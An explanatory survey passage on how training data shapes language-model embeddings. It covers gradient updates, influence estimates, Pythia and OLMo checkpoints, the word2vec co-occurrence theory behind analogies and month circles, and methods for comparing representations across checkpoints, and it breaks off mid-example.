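# Tracking embeddings through training to find how data shapes a language model

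## Embeddings, training data and what influence means

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. It computes with numbers, so it first converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors are called embeddings. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time as the model works through a very large body of text, the training corpus. By the end of training, the embeddings of similar words tend to lie close together.

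Researchers want to know which properties of the corpus determine the vectors' positions, and whether those positions affect what the model writes. They usually compare copies of one model saved at different points in training. This shows fairly directly that the vectors moved, but it isn't enough to show what moved them.

### One sentence through a model

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) runs the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" through a model called Pythia-1B. The next word should be "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

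A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. Most everyday words are single tokens, but the tokenizer splits rarer ones into fragments such as "teasp". Each token's input embedding is one row of a table called the input embedding matrix. In Pythia-1B, each row holds 2,048 numbers.

The input embedding of "keys" is the same in a sentence about pianos as in one about doors. The model's 16 layers then add context. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, called a hidden state, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at "cabinet" can therefore carry the information that the subject, "keys", was plural, which the input embedding of "cabinet" cannot.

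The model predicts the next token from h, the last layer's hidden state at the last token. A second matrix, the readout (also called the output embedding or unembedding matrix), again has one row per token. To get a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies h by that token's readout row w, number by number, and adds up the products, which is written ℓ = h · w. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "are" has a higher logit than "is", the model has got the agreement right.

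A model's weights are all the numbers that training adjusts, in both matrices and in the layers between them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. He and colleagues took a hidden state from Pythia-1B's checkpoint at step 1,000 and scored it twice. "Is" scored higher with the readout from that same checkpoint, but "are" scored higher with the readout from the end of training. It therefore matters which vectors a claim is about. "Representation" is the general term for input embeddings, hidden states and readout rows.

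Elsewhere, "embedding" often means a single vector for a whole text, such as those search engines use to compare documents. The two senses are related. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, note that the last token's final hidden state draws on all the text before it and often serves as the input to other tasks. But a finding about whole-text vectors may not hold for the rows of a vocabulary table.

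### How a training step moves the vectors

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text. The token that actually comes next is called the target. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the target. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, steps in the opposite direction.

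For the readout, the gradient is simple enough to work out by hand. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived it, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, give it in a compact form. Under the plainest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one prediction changes the readout row of token i by

η × (δ − p) × h

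where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step; δ is 1 if token i is the target and 0 if not; and p is the probability the model gave to token i.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the text continues with "are", the learning rate is 0.1, and the hidden state has two numbers, h = (1, 2). In an example this small, we can follow the arithmetic through to the new prediction.

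| Token | Probability before | Change in readout row | The change in numbers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.50 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) × h = −0.05h | (−0.05, −0.10) | 0.39 |
| are (target) | 0.30 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × h = +0.07h | (+0.07, +0.14) | 0.43 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) × h = −0.02h | (−0.02, −0.04) | 0.18 |

The row for "are" moves toward the hidden state. The rows for "is" and "was" move away from it, and "is" moves farther because the model had given it a higher probability. With the updated rows, the same hidden state gives "are" the highest probability. The example exaggerates the effect of one prediction, because Pythia's learning rates lie between 0.00012 and 0.001 and each training step combines about two million predictions. But in real training, too, every readout row moves at every prediction, and tokens that appear as targets after similar hidden states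 are pulled in similar directions.

Input embeddings get their gradient through the hidden state. The loss also pulls the hidden state toward the target's readout row and away from the probability-weighted average of all readout rows. This gradient passes back through the layers to the input rows of the tokens in the text. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) note in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* that the input row of a token gets no gradient if the token is absent from the batch, the text used in one training step. Pythia's batches hold 2,097,152 tokens, so the input row of a token that makes up one ten-millionth of the corpus gets a gradient at roughly one step in five. The same token's readout row gets a gradient at every step, which nearly always pushes it slightly away from the hidden states.

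Traces of the random starting positions can therefore remain after training. Papadimitriou and Prince split the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and followed them through the training of Pythia-12B. Only the top hundred ended up in an arrangement unrelated to their random starting one.

Real models depart from the simple rule in ways that make it harder to attribute an embedding's changes to particular data. Some use a single matrix for both input and output embeddings ("tied" embeddings), so every row moves at each prediction. Most large models also train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients and scales each weight's step by the usual size of its gradients. The running average can keep a row moving for a while after its token last appeared. Weight decay, which routinely pulls weights toward zero, can also shrink the row. Conjecture's *Basic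 facts about language models during training* (2023) shows that the overall size of Pythia's input embeddings rises quickly and then slowly falls, presumably because of weight decay.

Adam also changes the embeddings in a way that is easy to mistake for an effect of the text. Under SGD, the changes to the rows of the embedding table add up to zero, so the average row stays fixed. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that under Adam the changes no longer cancel, because the optimizer scales up the steps of rare tokens, and the vectors shift together away from the origin. They then trained small models (125 to 760 million parameters) on the same text with ordinary Adam and with a version that scales all tokens' steps alike. Similarity between the vectors correlated with human judgements of word similarity at 0.16 or less with ordinary Adam and at 0.55 or more with the modified version. So when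 two models differ in both optimizer and data, a difference between their embeddings is poor evidence about the data.

### From the corpus to the output

An account of how data shapes a model connects the corpus, corpus statistics, representation and output, in that order. The corpus is the text. Corpus statistics are numbers a researcher computes from it, such as how often "keys" occurs, or how often it occurs near "are". The representation is the model's vectors, and the output is its probabilities and any text it generates from them.

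Ordinary training does not use these statistics. It computes gradients from one batch of text after another, and a count may or may not capture what those gradients had in common. Even if a count fits the vectors well, the vectors could depend on some other property of the text that correlates with the count.

One can claim that a link between two quantities is an association, a prediction or a causal effect. An association means that the two vary together. A prediction means that one can be used to forecast the other in cases that weren't used to find the relation. A causal effect means that changing one would change the other. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) 
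makes a similar division, sorting the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction.

In *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the Pythia models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report an association and suggest a prediction. They counted how often the people and things in a trivia question had occurred in the training text up to each checkpoint. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to rise with this count after about step 65,000, some 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly showed no such association. The researchers suggest that such counts could predict whether a model of a given size will be able to recall a fact. The prediction might hold up well even if frequency did not cause the recall, since often-mentioned people also appear in more varied and more explicit sentences.

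To make a causal claim, Biderman and colleagues had to train again. They went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and otherwise repeated the run with the same text in the same order. This is a data intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the training data followed by retraining. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model matches occupations to stereotypical pronouns, stereotyped answers became less frequent in all four model sizes, and the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, began to favour the anti-stereotypical answer. Because the rest of the run stayed fixed, the drop is hard to attribute to anything but the pronouns. However, they measured only outputs, so the result links the training data to the model's behaviour but does not show which vectors mediated the effect.

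Most results from checkpoints are associations, which are easy to misread because nearly everything that grows during training correlates with everything else that does. Li and colleagues measured how many dimensions the hidden states of Pythia and OLMo models use during training. The number falls, grows, then shrinks again, and Pythia's agreement with the short-phrase statistics of its corpus peaks near the end of the growth. This timing is better evidence of a link than two quantities that simply rise together, but it doesn't show whether the change in dimensions produced the agreement or some third change produced both. In a similar case, Papadimitriou and Prince found that function words such as "the" settle earlier than words such as "cat". Function words are also far more frequent, and the two researchers say they cannot tell which property is responsible.

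### The leave-one-out effect

Influence, strictly speaking, is a causal matter: what would the model do differently if a particular piece of data had been missing? The leave-one-out effect puts a number on this. Train a model on the corpus, train it again on the corpus minus one example, and compare the loss on some test text:

effect of the example = loss without it − loss with it

With this sign convention, a positive number means the example helped. Papers differ on the convention, and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses both.

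In the three-token case, the probability of "are" would have stayed at 0.30 without the training sentence, for a loss of 1.20. With the sentence, the loss is 0.85, so its effect is a reduction of 0.35, measured immediately after that step on the same hidden state. By the end of training, the effect might be close to zero, because the model will have learned the same thing from thousands of other sentences with plural subjects. Wang and colleagues show how later examples can reduce the influence of an earlier, similar one.

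The textbook definition of influence treats the corpus as an unordered collection, which fits large models poorly because they often train on their text only once. Wang and colleagues therefore define influence for a single training run. The starting weights and every batch stay the same, except that one example is removed from the batch at one step, and training then continues as before. Under this definition, two identical copies of a sentence can have different effects, depending on when the model trained on each.

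Computing influence exactly takes a new training run, or a large part of one, for every example, so researchers use estimates such as influence functions, which need no retraining. Wang and colleagues' estimate gives each training example a vector called a data value embedding. The dot product of this vector with the gradient of the test loss approximates the leave-one-out effect. The vector represents the example's effect on the weights and is not one of the embeddings in the model's vocabulary table.

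Studies of memorisation show how much the definition matters. Biderman and colleagues, working with Pythia models, counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They found that a passage's place in the training order made little difference. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines memorisation as the causal effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict it. In its estimates, also on Pythia, memorisation depends on data order and learning rate. These results need not conflict, because a model can complete a predictable passage word for word without having trained on it, and only the first measure counts that as memorisation.

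### Pythia and OLMo

To identify the text a model was trained on between two checkpoints, a researcher needs the checkpoints, the corpus and the data order (the record of which text went into which training step). Most developers do not release these. Open-weights models typically come as final checkpoints without their training data, a practice that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) contrast with fully open releases in *Olmo 3*. This leaves few models suitable for such research. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills appear, needed public checkpoints at fairly close intervals and used models from Pythia, two generations of OLMo and LLM360.

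Pythia is a set of 16 models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Half of them trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and half on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one every 1,000 steps, and ten more in the first 512 steps. A published tool rebuilds the contents of any training batch. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens and the training run used 300 billion, so the models may not have trained on all of it. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge anyone counting words to count them in the batches.

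The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo in February 2024. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes models of 1 and 7 billion parameters that trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, with hundreds of checkpoints and enough records to reconstruct every batch. The smaller model ties its embeddings and the larger does not, so their embedding rows follow different update rules. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) dates the release of OLMo 2 to November 2024 and Olmo 3 to November 2025. Olmo 3 has up to 32 billion parameters, and Ettinger and colleagues released all its intermediate checkpoints and the text mixes used in training. However, according to *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), the reproduction data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed after training, when a placeholder replaced the text of some PDFs, so an exact rerun would now lack some of the original text.

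A data order also includes how the documents are divided into sequences. Training code joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, so one sequence may hold the end of a recipe and the beginning of a court ruling. *Paloma* (2023) asks users of its benchmark to fix the training order, and notes that they must therefore train on the same joined sequences.

Even Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and the model trains on 2.1 billion tokens between one and the next. The data order identifies each of those tokens, but the embedding vectors are saved only at the checkpoints. To see how the vectors change in between, a researcher has to load the earlier checkpoint and rerun the training from there.

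## Predicting embeddings from word co-occurrence

For one family of simple models, researchers can calculate from the corpus both the embeddings and the order in which their features appear during training. The best known is word2vec, published by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. Word2vec gives each word a fixed vector, has no layers that add context, and learns only from co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other. It can't write a sentence, but theorists have worked out how training turns text into its vectors in far more detail than for any large language model, and some of the shapes they derived also appear in large models.

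### What word2vec fits

Word2vec goes through the corpus and pairs every word with its neighbours, the words within a set distance on either side. Each word has a centre vector, used when it is the centre word, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbour. For every real pair, training increases the dot product of the centre word's centre vector and the neighbour's context vector. It also picks k words at random and decreases the dot product of the same centre vector with each of their context vectors. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real rather than random as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the pair's dot product.

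Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this procedure aims for. Suppose a given pair of words comes up A times as a real pair and, on average, B times as a random one. Training then tries to maximise

A × ln σ(x) + B × ln σ(−x)

At the maximum the slope is zero, so A × σ(−x) = B × σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, the best dot product is x = ln(A/B).

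For example, take a corpus with a million pairs, in which "coffee" is the centre word 1,000 times and "cup" is the neighbour 2,000 times. If words fell at random, the two would meet twice, so with k = 1, B is 2. If they actually meet 40 times, the best dot product is ln 20, or about 3.0. Linguists already had a name for this quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(i, j) = ln [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

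Here P(i, j) is the share of all pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares of the two words on their own. For larger k, the best dot product is the PMI minus ln k.

So if the vectors were long enough, their dot products would reproduce a table of the PMI of every pair of words in the vocabulary. Writing a large table as the product of two much thinner ones is called matrix factorisation. Levy and Goldberg called it implicit here because word2vec never builds the table.

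In practice the vectors are never long enough to match the PMI table exactly. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, and their longest vectors had 1,000 numbers. They could say that training fits frequent pairs more closely, but not which vectors it produces. Words that never occur together are another problem, because their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg tried setting all negative values to zero and compressing the table directly, using the standard method for finding the closest low-dimensional fit. The resulting vectors matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec's did. But they got at most 45% of grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest" right, against 63% for word2vec, which showed that word2vec wasn't finding the closest fit to that table.

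### A target with an exact solution

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, got further by changing the problem slightly. Near x = 0, the curve ln σ(x) is close to a parabola, so they put the parabola in its place. Apart from constants, the loss for one pair then becomes

(A + B) × x²/4 − (A − B) × x

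This is lowest at x = 2(A − B)/(A + B). With one random pair for each real one, A is proportional to P(i, j) and B to P(i)P(j), so the new target for each pair is

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The numerator is the pair's co-occurrence minus the level expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance has M* = (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67, and a pair that never co-occurs has M* = (0 − 1)/0.5 = −2.

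| Co-occurrence relative to chance | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| never | −2 | minus infinity |
| half as often | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| as often | 0 | 0 |
| twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 100 times as often | 1.96 | 4.61 |

The two measures nearly agree when two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts. Even when the rate is far from chance, M* stays between −2 and 2, so a pair that happens never to co-occur can't dominate the fit.

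The factor A + B still gives common pairs more weight than rare ones, and finding the best low-dimensional fit with arbitrary weights is a hard computational problem. Karkada and colleagues therefore reweighted the pairs so that all of them count equally. Word2vec already skips many occurrences of very frequent words, which has a similar effect. They also gave each word one vector instead of two. With these changes, training minimizes the sum of (w_i · w_j − M*(i, j))² over all pairs of words, a problem mathematicians solved long ago.

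The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The multiplication scales it by its eigenvalue, λ. Each eigenvector describes a pattern of co-occurrence among words, and λ measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for. A word vector with 200 numbers has one coordinate for each of the 200 patterns with the largest λ. Each coordinate is the word's number in that eigenvector times √λ.

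Four words with invented values of M* are enough to see this:

| | actor | actress | monk | nun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actor | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| actress | 0.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| monk | −0.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| nun | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

This table has two patterns, one separating the theatre from the monastery, with λ = 4, and the other separating men from women, with λ = 1. The word vectors are (1, 0.5) for "actor", (1, −0.5) for "actress", (−1, 0.5) for "monk" and (−1, −0.5) for "nun". The dot product of any two vectors equals the table entry for those words. For "actor" and "nun", it is −1 − 0.25 = −1.25. Rotating all four vectors together would not change their dot products, so the corpus determines the words' relative positions but not their individual coordinates.

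### One feature at a time

Karkada and colleagues also solved for the route that the vectors take during training. Let s² be the strength of a pattern in the embeddings, meaning the sum of all the words' squared coordinates on it. If the vectors start out very small, s² grows exponentially at rate λ, then slows down and levels off at λ. It gets about halfway at time

τ = (1/λ) × ln(λ/s²(0))

where s²(0) is its strength at the start. Time here depends on the learning rate and doesn't count training steps.

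In the four-word example, suppose both patterns start at s²(0) = 0.0001. The theatre pattern has τ = ln(40,000)/4, or about 2.6, and the gender pattern has τ = ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The two words for performers move like this:

| Time | actor | actress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.005, 0.005) | (0.005, −0.005) |
| 2.65 | (0.71, 0.02) | (0.71, −0.02) |
| 5 | (1.00, 0.06) | (1.00, −0.06) |
| 9.21 | (1.00, 0.35) | (1.00, −0.35) |
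| 15 | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.00, −0.50) |

At time 5, the vectors for "actor" and "actress" are almost the same, but by time 15 they have separated. The calculation uses the same co-occurrence statistics throughout, so searching the text between these two checkpoints would not reveal a cause. The gender pattern appears late only because its eigenvalue is smaller. In a real training run, the text varies from batch to batch, so a sudden change could come from the text in those batches or from a smaller eigenvalue.

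To check that they hadn't simplified too much, Karkada and colleagues trained their model and ordinary word2vec on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. They also factorised the tables directly, without training. The main test was the Google analogy set, with questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". They also measured how well the similarities between vectors correlated with human ratings of word pairs in a collection called MEN.

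| Method | Google analogies | Correlation with MEN ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| solvable model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| M*, factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| PMI with negatives set to zero, factorised directly | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI, factorised directly | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Factorising M* directly comes within two percentage points of word2vec. Factorising PMI does badly because most of the fit goes towards matching its huge negative values for word pairs that rarely co-occur.

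The patterns matched as well. In both trained models, the strongest pattern picked out first names and surnames, the second government and the third geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. The hundredth had no recognisable meaning. The steps were less clean in ordinary word2vec, where the patterns mixed a little as they grew. When the researchers introduced their simplifications one by one, the parabola hardly changed the course of training, and the reweighting produced the clean separation.

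In this model, a researcher could also find a document's leave-one-out effect without retraining, by subtracting its word pairs from the counts and factorising M* again. For 10,000 words, building and factorising the table takes about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. However, two documents with the same pair counts have the same effect, even if one contradicts the other.

### Why analogies work

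In the four-word example, "actor" minus "actress" plus "nun" is (−1, 0.5), which is the vector for "monk". Real word vectors behave this way too, most famously with king − man + woman ≈ queen, although the training objective does not require it.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* by treating a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is male or female. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words a word appears with, so the co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, is a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of this product, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI table then has one pattern for each attribute, plus possibly a constant one, and changing a word from male to female shifts its vector by the same amount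 whatever its other attributes are.

Without the logarithm, the table also has patterns for combinations of attributes, such as royal and female together, and these spoil the analogies as the vectors gain dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference on Wikipedia. On the standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios gave better accuracy than the ratios themselves, and that accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions.

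Their model also explains an older finding that analogy arithmetic still works after someone deletes every sentence containing both words of a male–female pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table, and deleting all the male–female pairs changes only 256 cells. The strength of the gender pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from the deletion grows at most with the square root of that number. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out such pairs in the Wikipedia table, they lost little accuracy.

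This makes it hard to trace a direction in the embeddings to particular documents. The evidence for the gender direction is spread over the whole vocabulary, in every sentence where "king" appears near "his" or "queen" near "her". The direction does not need the sentences that seem the obvious source, those about kings and queens.

The model is an idealisation. Real attributes aren't fully independent, and the co-occurrence counts for a word such as "bank" combine several meanings. But Korchinski and colleagues relaxed the assumption that every combination of attributes exists as a word. In a version with twelve attributes, they removed 85% of the words at random and added noise, and the analogies still held.

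### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from M*. On Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, have about the same relative co-occurrence as June and August. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes their relative co-occurrence.

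The calculation is easiest to follow with seasons. Suppose M* is 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring seasons and 0.4 for opposite ones:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| summer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| winter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Each row is the one above it shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.6, 0, −0.6, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with λ = 0.6. By symmetry, (0, 1, 0, −1) is another with the same λ. The other two eigenvectors are a constant pattern, which drops out when we subtract the average vector, and an alternating pattern with λ = 0.2. If we plot the seasons on the two strongest patterns that remain, they lie on a circle in calendar order, with spring at the right, summer at the top, autumn at the left and winter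 at the bottom.

With twelve months, the two lists become a cosine and a sine wave that each complete one cycle a year, which gives twelve points on a circle. The weaker patterns are waves that complete two or more cycles a year. They bend the circle out of its plane, so in three dimensions the months lie on a saddle-shaped loop that the researchers compare to a Pringle.

The same reasoning applies to sequences that don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues derived an open, rippled curve for historical years and found one in vectors made from Wikipedia. The curve in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the events of those years that they break the symmetry. For the US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states, and correctly predicted that the strongest patterns would vary slowly across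 the map.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the method to categories. In WordNet, a database that arranges words into a tree from general to specific, words closer together on the tree co-occur more often. They prove that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance on the tree, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues separate the broadest categories, such as plants and animals, and patterns with smaller eigenvalues separate narrower ones, such as birds and fish or flowers and trees. Since patterns with larger eigenvalues also grow sooner, a word2vec-like model should learn to tell plants from animals before birds from fish.

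### How much carries over to language models

Karkada and colleagues looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the hidden state at the last token. The months formed a circle, the years formed a curve, and the geographic states formed a rough map. Nava and Wyart found their divisions in the readout of an earlier Gemma model.

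The agreement is in the shapes and relative strengths of the patterns, with exceptions. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 have more similar vectors than their distance in time would suggest. For the states, Karkada and colleagues had to leave out Gemma's strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name has two tokens. Google has not released Gemma's training text, so they compared the model with counts from Wikipedia. They also used only the finished model, so they did not test the predicted order of learning in Gemma.

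A shape's usefulness isn't needed to explain why it appears in a language model's embeddings. Training might favour a circle of months because it helps a model work out which month comes five months after November. Similarly, earlier researchers explained the geometry of categories by what it lets a model do, such as changing "bird" to "fish" without changing whether the word refers to an animal. But word2vec-like models have the same circles and hierarchies and never do either task. Usefulness could still reinforce the shapes in a larger model. The circle also persists in word embeddings after researchers delete all co-occurrences between months, so it doesn't depend only on sentences that list them.

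Attention, the mechanism by which a language model's layers pass information from one token to another, may help explain why pair counts matter so much in a model that processes whole passages. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average attention between tokens correlates strongly with how often they co-occur. The layers would then, on average, mix the vectors of words that often occur together. However, this is a correlation in trained models, not a derivation like the one for word2vec.

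The derivation itself rests on several assumptions that language models break:

- Tied weights. The exact solution gives each word a single vector. With separate vectors for centre words and neighbours, one can stretch or skew the first set and compensate in the second without changing any dot product between them, so the counts no longer determine the geometry and the starting weights matter. Many language models likewise have separate input embeddings and readout rows. Separate vectors can also fit patterns with negative eigenvalues, about half of those in M*, which a single set cannot. Karkada and colleagues give this as the reason their 2026 formulas usually miss the overall scale of the patterns.
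- Small initial weights. The formula for τ describes vectors that start close to zero. In the 2025 experiments it also worked well with word2vec's usual, larger starting values, so this assumption may matter less than the others.
- Reweighting. The solution counts all word pairs equally. Ordinary language-model training counts every predicted token, so common words have far more influence. It also usually relies on Adam, which moves the embeddings in ways of its own, while the derivation assumes plain gradient descent.
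- No context. M* records how often two words appear near each other, but not which came first or what else was in the sentence. A language model uses both.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. In "The keys to the cabinet", pair counts can link "keys" with "are" and "cabinet" with "is", but they can't show which noun is the subject. The word "may" is a smaller case of the same problem. Its word2vec-style vector lies off the circle of months because "may" is usually a verb. In Gemma, the same distortion appears when the prompt is just "May", but it fades from layer to layer when the prompt mentions months.

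An exact solution published in July 2026 covers deeper networks, though in a different setting. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a network that learns from labelled examples with two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. They ask whether the direction from circles to squares is the same for red objects as for blue ones, much as one might compare actor − actress with monk − nun. Their measure is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they are parallel. By the end of training in a network with one hidden layer, it reaches

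(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

where ν₁ describes the inputs and ν₂ the targets. Each is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour, relative to the strength of shape alone. If both are 0.25, the final similarity is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. But if the weights start out very small, the similarity first rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before it drops.

This network doesn't learn from co-occurrence, so the word2vec account applies to it only by analogy. Still, Karkada and colleagues described a similar effect in word embeddings in 2025. As the vectors encode more patterns, the direction shared by pairs such as "went" and "going" first becomes clearer and then blurs, because the later patterns are mostly noise. In both cases, a concept's direction can deteriorate late in training even though the data stay the same.

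Yang and colleagues used a recent language model, Gemma 4, to test a different prediction, that the nonlinear functions inside a network make concept directions less parallel. When they disabled one such function, the directions became more parallel for all 18 concepts they tried, each a translation between two languages. Neither group tracked a language model across checkpoints to see whether its concept directions also sharpen and then blur.

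## Measuring how representations change between checkpoints

Researchers have no formula for when a pattern should appear in a large language model's vectors, so they load checkpoints and measure the vectors in each. They have to decide which checkpoints to load, which vectors to take from them and how to compare the sets of vectors. They also need a baseline, the value the comparison would give if the model had learned nothing relevant.

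### Choosing checkpoints, vectors and baselines

Much of the change happens early in training, and evenly spaced checkpoints would miss it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and every 10,000 steps after that.

Another approach is to look for sudden changes first. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) plotted a model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement over training and the similarity of its hidden states at different checkpoints, then picked checkpoints on either side of the big changes. This saves a lot of computing, but a large difference between checkpoints chosen this way is to be expected. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* describes an automatic version that fits a statistical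 model to summaries of the weights, such as their average size, and divides the run into phases. The post tests it only on a small network that learns modular addition.

A single checkpoint can also mislead because models fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a first round of training on artificial data helps a language model. For one 500-million-parameter model, the benefit was 2.93 points at step 10,000 but averaged −0.28 points over six checkpoints.

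Input embeddings and readout rows are enough for questions about words in isolation. Questions that depend on context require hidden states, usually from one layer, which the researcher gets by running the same text through every checkpoint. The tokenizer also limits comparisons with dictionaries or human ratings, which can only be matched to whole words. Of the 50,688 rows in Pythia's vocabulary table, about 28,000 are whole words or beginnings of words.

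We can use the random vectors at step 0 or random groups of words as a baseline. A correlation of 0.1 between the embeddings and part of speech means little until we know the correlation for random groups. If there is a second training run with a different random seed, comparing the two runs shows which changes happen regardless of the starting point.

### Why coordinates mislead

Within a single run, subtracting a word's old vector from its new one shows how far the vector moved, but not whether the word's relation to other words changed. As with the word2vec vectors, rotating the whole set changes every coordinate but preserves the distances and dot products between vectors. Adam's common shift and the shrinkage from weight decay also move every vector without necessarily changing which words are neighbours.

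In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed directions in the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that after about step 1,000 most of them were nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A researcher who takes the direction for "plural" from the finished model and looks for it at step 500 may therefore find nothing, even if the early model distinguishes plurals. Comparing coordinates is even less useful for two models trained from different random starts, because the first coordinate of one need not correspond to the first coordinate of the other.

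One solution, alignment, is to rotate the old vectors as close as possible to the new ones and study only the differences that remain. Some methods also allow stretching, which makes the two sets easier to match but can hide real changes in distance. The other solution is to discard the coordinates and keep only the distances between words. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell. Neuroscientists call this approach representational similarity analysis (RSA) and use it to compare brain recordings.

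### Representational similarity analysis with four words

Suppose a model has four words, each with a vector of two numbers, and we have three checkpoints:

| Word | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) |
| dog | (5, 0) | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |
| eat | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| sleep | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | (−2, 5) |

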